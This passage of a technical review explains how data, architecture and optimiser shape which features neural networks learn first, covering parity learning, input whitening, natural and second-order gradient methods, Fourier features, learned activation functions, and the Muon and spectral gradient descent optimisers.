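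With 16 bits, of which 8 are relevant, there are 12,870 possible sets. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and solving a few more than 16 of these equations usually identifies the right set. Gradient descent cannot solve them this way because it works from averages over examples. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) recounts the earlier results. Kearns showed in 1998 that any algorithm restricted to such averages needs exponentially many of them to learn parities in the worst case. In 2022, Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks can learn parities of a few bits, and that accuracy jumps suddenly after a long period in which the loss does not improve. Networks can also learn parities more easily when the input bits are not uniform.

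Paren compared a three-layer perceptron with a small transformer on parities that depended on half of the input bits. Given 10,000 training steps, the perceptron learned parities on up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and on up to 22 bits from 80,000. The 8,000 examples cover only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, so the perceptron had not just memorised the answers.

The transformer also succeeded on 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. When every batch contained new examples, it failed on anything above 10 bits. The table gives its training and test accuracy, first with 10,000 steps and then with a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

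| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, proportional steps | 22 bits, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% | 83.1% / 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% | 82.2% / 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% | 90.4% / 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% | 87.6% / 60.0% |
| 240,000 | Not reported | 100% / 100% | 77.1% / 70.2% |

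The transformer memorised small training sets but could not fit large ones in a fixed number of steps, so the drop in test accuracy reflects slow optimisation rather than poor generalisation. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the training set removed most of the problem, but on 22 bits the largest training set was still harder to fit than one a tenth of its size. The middle columns use the same number of steps for 8,000 examples, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% roughly shows how much results vary between sets of runs.

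When Paren then made the labels unreliable, the transformer coped better with the wrong ones, while the perceptron tended to memorise them. The perceptron coped better with long parities, especially when it had plenty of data. In another test, five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training set but usually failed to learn the reliable parity if it had 10 or more bits. Unlimited new examples helped the perceptron but often made the transformer worse.

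Here the covariance does not change with the number of relevant bits, the reliability of the labels or the architecture, so it cannot predict which parity a network learns first, how many examples that takes or how accurate the network becomes. The comparison between the architectures is less clear-cut because, at the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron, and it used a lower learning rate, dropout and weight decay. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

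## Does removing the bias improve generalisation?

The data, the architecture and the optimiser all contribute to these biases, so changing any of the three can weaken them. Researchers have whitened the inputs, given networks high-frequency features, replaced activation functions and designed optimisers that make networks learn several directions at equal speed. Each change improves generalisation on some tasks and worsens it on others, depending mostly on whether the original bias favoured the useful part of the target.

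### Whitening the inputs

Whitening speeds up training because gradient descent no longer learns slowly along the low-variance directions. It can also discard information that a network needs, as Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. Their theorem covers any model with a fully connected first layer whose random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, trained by ordinary or stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples). Such a model's predictions depend on the inputs only through the inner products between examples, $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$.

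The first layer shows why. Let $Z$ hold its outputs on the training set, with one column per example. A gradient step changes the first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs, so it changes their outputs to

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\,K$$

and the inputs appear only inside $K$. Inner products fix all lengths and angles, so they determine the dataset up to a rotation. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a network from using higher-order statistics. It means that the network learns equally well from the data and from a rotated copy.

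If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes all the examples equally long and perpendicular to one another, whatever they originally looked like. If the test images are whitened together with the training images, the network cannot relate a test image to the training images, and its accuracy falls to chance. The network can still interpolate between the training images if the whitening step uses only those. With more examples than dimensions, $K$ keeps part of its information, and the theory predicts that whitening does little harm once examples far outnumber dimensions.

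On CIFAR-10, linear models and perceptrons trained on fully whitened data did perform at chance when there were fewer examples than dimensions. The perceptrons recovered slowly as the dataset grew, and whitening still lowered their performance by 20% when there were about ten times as many examples as dimensions. Wadia and colleagues calculate that whitening removes only about 5% of the numbers needed to describe a dataset of that size. These are exactly as many as a covariance matrix contains, and they evidently matter a great deal. A convolutional network, to which the theorem does not apply, also generalised worse after whitening.

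Removing the bias can harm generalisation even in linear regression with more examples than dimensions. Whitening leaves the final least-squares fit unchanged, but it makes the model fit every direction at the same speed, so early stopping no longer filters out the low-variance directions. This makes predictions worse if the signal lies mainly along the high-variance directions.

On the bigger datasets, perceptrons trained on whitened data needed about a hundredth as many passes to reach the same training accuracy as those trained on unwhitened data.

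### Second-order optimisation

Second-order methods equalise learning speeds without changing the data. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In linear regression this matrix is Σ, so Newton's method makes the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data. Wadia and colleagues extended the argument to very wide networks, where the number of parameters takes the place of the number of input dimensions. Second-order methods should therefore generalise worse than gradient descent even on large datasets. In a small convolutional network, the Gauss-Newton method, a close relative of Newton's, reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent. It ended with a lower training loss but a higher test loss than gradient descent.

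Practical second-order methods usually equalise learning speeds across directions only partly. Wadia and colleagues mixed the curvature matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it. With equal parts of each, directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 learn at relative speeds of about 2, 1 and 0.02. The first two speeds differ by a factor of about two instead of 100, but the third direction remains slow. On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, roughly this mixture reached a lower test loss than gradient descent, in fewer steps.

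In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) worked out when learning all directions in the data at the same speed improves generalisation. They studied linear regression with more dimensions than examples, where many solutions fit the training data exactly and the optimiser determines which one the model reaches. Natural gradient descent here multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' true covariance.

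The earlier two-weight model, trained on the single example $(3, 0.5)$ with label 1, shows the trade-off. If the inputs have variances 9 and 0.25, gradient descent reaches weights of about $(0.32, 0.05)$, while natural gradient descent reaches $(0.17, 1)$, so each input contributes half of the output. The table gives the expected squared error on new inputs for two possible sets of true weights. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in both cases.

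| True weights | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| $(1/3, 0)$, high-variance input only | 0.0015 | 0.5 |
| $(0, 2)$, low-variance input only | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Gradient descent predicts almost perfectly when the label depends on the high-variance input, but does worse than a predictor that ignores the inputs when the label depends on the low-variance one. Amari and colleagues proved more generally that gradient descent has lower error from unlearned signal than natural gradient descent when the true weights are about equally large in all directions, and higher error when they are concentrated in the low-variance directions.

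Label noise also favours natural gradient descent over gradient descent. With γ dimensions per example and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error that noise causes in natural gradient descent after full training is $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$, the lowest that any method of this type can achieve. However, gradient descent can do better with early stopping, which reduces the noise it fits.

These benefits require the true covariance. If the method uses the covariance of the training examples instead, it reaches the same fit as gradient descent by a different path. Amari and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled images to estimate the corresponding matrix for neural networks. They trained small ReLU networks to imitate other networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Natural gradient descent did better than gradient descent when the labels were noisy or the network being imitated was too complex for the small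 network to match. With fewer unlabelled images, its results moved closer to those of gradient descent, and a mixture of the two methods was sometimes better than either.

Wadia et al. and Amari et al. published compatible results at about the same time. The differences in variance that whitening removes are useful if they indicate where the signal lies, and misleading otherwise.

### Fourier features and periodic activations

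Some tasks need high function frequencies. For example, a network can store a photograph as a function from a pixel's position to its colour, and it can store a three-dimensional scene in a similar way. The colour can change abruptly from one pixel to the next at an edge, so a network that fits low frequencies first will produce a blurred picture for much of its training.

Fourier input features replace each coordinate $x$ with $\sin(w_jx)$ and $\cos(w_jx)$ at several frequencies $w_j$. A rapidly varying target can then be a linear function of the new inputs. The flower-shaped curve of Rahaman and colleagues made high frequencies easier to learn for the same reason.

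The frequencies of random Fourier features have to suit the spacing of the examples. In the kernel that Combette and colleagues derived for these features, the standard deviation of the frequencies, $\sigma_f$, controls both learning speed and how far a label's influence reaches. The table assumes frequencies centred on zero.

| $\sigma_f$ | Learning speed at frequency 10, relative to a constant | Similarity of inputs 0.1 apart |
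|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.0003 |

At $\sigma_f = 40$, the model learns the wave almost as fast as it learns a constant, but a label has practically no effect on predictions 0.1 away. This does little harm if the training points are much closer together than 0.1, as the pixels of a detailed photograph can be. If the points are 0.1 apart, the model can fit all of them while learning little about the values between them.

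Periodic activations, such as the sine function, instead create the waves inside the network. They carry a similar risk, and Ramasinghe and colleagues' deeper sine networks produced erratic curves.

### Learned activation functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the activation function that generalised best on each task, instead of choosing one by hand. They represented the function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or periodic. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to lower the error on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight paths between training examples.

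The search found little to improve in image classification. Starting from ReLU on MNIST, it arrived at a function very similar to GELU, which is already widely used. Starting from a flat line, it found wave-shaped functions that worked about as well as ReLU. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits these datasets because researchers refined their designs on such tasks.

The results changed when networks had to predict the class number as a continuous quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Learned activations then clearly improved accuracy, and more complex networks were more accurate. But class numbers have little to do with appearance. A 1 looks more like a 7 than like a 2, so this target changes unusually sharply between similar images. The improvement may be smaller for quantities that change smoothly with the image.

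Tables of real-world data are a more natural test, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU perceptrons generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which split the data at thresholds in single columns, but perceptrons with learned activations matched the trees. Learning a separate function for each input column worked best and produced sharp boundaries like those of the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some, ReLU was already nearly good enough.

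Teney and colleagues also tested whether an activation function can change which feature a network relies on, using images that paired an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. The ReLU network used only the digit. With an activation optimised for the photograph, the network relied more on the photograph, but after enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit. Finding this activation also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know which feature they wanted the network to use.

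The largest gains were on arithmetic tasks that often show grokking, where a network fits its training set long before it generalises. For addition modulo 27, in which the count returns to 0 after 26, the search found a sine-like activation that made the network converge about ten times faster than ReLU did. Over 22 such tasks, a single activation learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some networks with learned activations lost accuracy if training continued, but the ReLU networks did not.

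The method requires a lot of computation because it trains many networks to find one function, and Teney and colleagues tested it mainly on small perceptrons. Their results show that a weaker simplicity bias can help on some practical tasks, but don't provide a way to identify those tasks in advance.

### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, changes the bias through its weight updates. Developers have adopted it for large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, because it trains them quickly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this speed.

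The gradient for a layer is a matrix $G$ with the same shape as its weights. Its singular value decomposition is $G = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their strengths. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to $G$. Muon first averages $G$ over recent steps and then aims for the update

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,UV^\top$$

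which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If the gradient has strengths 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves a hundred times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves equally far in both. Muon approximates this result with a fast iterative method. Spectral gradient descent, the simplified version that most of the theory covers, computes it exactly and does not average over steps.

Muon does not whiten the data. In linear regression with a single output, the gradient has only one nonzero singular value, so spectral gradient descent steps in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent and changes only the step length. It therefore still learns high-variance directions first. The two methods step in different directions when the gradient has several nonzero singular values, as it does in networks with several outputs or hidden layers.

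In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the modes one by one, each in time proportional to $1/s$ for a mode of strength $s$. Spectral gradient descent instead increases the matching weights in both layers at a constant rate. The product of the two weights must reach $s$, so each weight must reach $\sqrt{s}$, which takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. All the modes grow together, and the weak ones finish first. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025).

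### Spurious pixels

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the same difference appears in a convolutional network trained with the full version of Muon. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST digit, at a position that depended on the class, so both the digit and the pixel predicted the label. They tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a wrong class.

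With a pixel of intensity 1, the SGD network relied almost entirely on the digit until its accuracy on plain digits peaked. The Muon network's accuracy peaked at a lower level, and by then the network was already using the pixel. At the end of training, when the two features disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

As the pixel became brighter, the ranking reversed. SGD learns the strongest feature first, which protects it from a faint pixel but makes it learn a bright one before the digit. Muon learns the bright pixel and the digit together. This matches the earlier finding that a spurious feature's size affects how much networks rely on it. However, the main comparison uses the best accuracy each network reached on plain digits at any point in training, and stopping at that point in practice would require test images without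 the spurious feature.

### Shared structure

Learning features in order can also help a network detect that several tasks are the same. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each domain had its own layer, and all shared one hidden layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The task was always to map the numbers 1 to 4 to the same four vectors, but each input domain encoded the numbers differently.

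Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains. Each input domain appeared with the output domain of the same number and with the next one, linking all the domains in a ring. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires. Spectral gradient descent's shared layer had a much higher rank, apparently because it had memorised the pairs separately.

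Small transformers gave a similar result with the full version of Muon. They learned to continue sequences that cycled through the numbers 1 to 8 in fixed steps, such as 1, 4, 7, 2 for steps of 3. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon predicted steps of −2 poorly. Presenting the training data in a planned order did not help Muon, but controlling the order in which the weights learned did.

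These tasks were designed so that a simple shared rule would generalise, and the networks were tiny. The results show that Muon can miss a rule that SGD finds, but not how often this happens in large models. Comparing the two optimisers directly on large language models is difficult because nobody yet knows how to train such models stably with plain SGD.

### Rare classes and useless variance

On imbalanced data, learning the strongest features first is a disadvantage. Suppose each class has its own feature, and one class makes up 50% of the examples and another 1%. The correlations between features and labels are then 0.5 and 0.01, so a two-layer linear network trained by gradient descent takes about fifty times as long to learn the rare class as the common one. Spectral gradient descent learns both at the same rate. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, Vasudeva and colleagues found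 this advantage with Muon, which learned all the features much faster than gradient descent when some were far rarer than others.

High variance can also slow gradient descent when it has nothing to do with the label. Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, studied the target $(u \cdot x)^2$ with a spike of variance $1 + \rho$ at right angles to $u$. The network adds up the squared outputs of its neurons. Early in gradient descent, its squared weights grow exponentially at these rates:

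- 24 along the useful direction $u$,
- $8(1+\rho)$ along the spike,
- 8 along every other direction.

With $\rho = 10$, the rate along the spike is 88, so the weights first turn towards a useless direction. Training also needs smaller steps to remain stable. Spectral gradient descent uses only the signs of these three gradients, so the weights initially grow equally fast in every direction. Growth then stops along the spike and the other useless directions but continues along $u$.

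Braun and colleagues proved upper limits on the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the limits are $\sqrt{d+\rho}$ for spectral gradient descent and $\rho\log d$ for gradient descent, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and $\rho = 10{,}000$, they are about 140 and 92,000 steps. With $\rho = 10$, both are around 100, so the theorem shows no clear advantage for spectral gradient descent when the spike is weak. Gradient descent does eventually find $u$ in this model.

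In another simulation, the variances followed a power law and $u$ lay among the low-variance directions. Spectral gradient descent turned towards $u$ during training, while gradient descent remained nearly perpendicular to it. The loss fluctuated heavily for both methods and did not show this difference.

The spike contains no information about the label, so learning it early wastes training time. The bright pixel predicts every training label, so if a network learns it early, further training does little to reduce its reliance on the pixel. Equalising learning speeds helps against large distracting features of both kinds, but it also makes a network learn small spurious features faster.

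### Language, vision and batch size

In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's update separately. Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW did better on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that Muon helps when a task needs many directions in the weights to stay active.

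Measurements on a language model with 124 million parameters fit that explanation. In one attention layer, the effective rank of the weights, which is higher when the singular values are more equal, was 58 with Muon and 22 with AdamW, but each figure comes from a single run. The reversal between language and vision is also weak evidence. The two tests differ in data, task and architecture, and the paper's text, which an AI system wrote almost entirely, gives no loss or accuracy figures for the reversal.

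Batch size further complicates the comparison, because small batches can restore part of the bias that Muon removes. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, explain this through the noise in the gradient. For a single mode, spectral gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign. If the gradient is $g$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the sign is sometimes wrong, and the average update is

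$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{g}{\sigma} \qquad \text{for small } g$$

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 produce equal updates of 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average updates are 0.08 and 0.008, so the size of the gradient matters again.

The table applies this to a two-layer linear network with modes of strength 1 and 0.1, both starting at 0.001. It shows when each mode is half learned. Each method has its own unit of time, so only the ratio of the two times can be compared between rows.

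| Method | Growth of a mode $a$ | Strong mode | Weak mode | Ratio, weak to strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2a(s-a)$ | 3.5 | 23 | 6.7 |
| Spectral, no noise | $2\sqrt{a}$ until $a = s$ | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Spectral, strong noise | $\sqrt{a}\,(s-a)$ | 1.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Strong noise makes spectral gradient descent learn the strong mode first again, though the gap between modes is smaller than with gradient descent. The theory predicts that adding layers widens this gap. Jacobs and Burkholz saw longer delays between modes in their simulations than the theory predicts, possibly because the theory treats the noise as equally strong in all directions.

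Jacobs and Burkholz also trained larger networks with Muon. In a vision transformer on ImageNet, smaller batches gave weights of lower effective rank at every learning rate tested, and larger batches tended to reduce validation accuracy. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Larger batches also meant fewer steps, because every run used the same amount of text. When they raised the learning rate to compensate, the increase fell to 0.3%.

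Batch noise does not always restore enough of the bias to help. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained in batches on the seven-domain task, but spectral gradient descent still failed on the unseen pairs.
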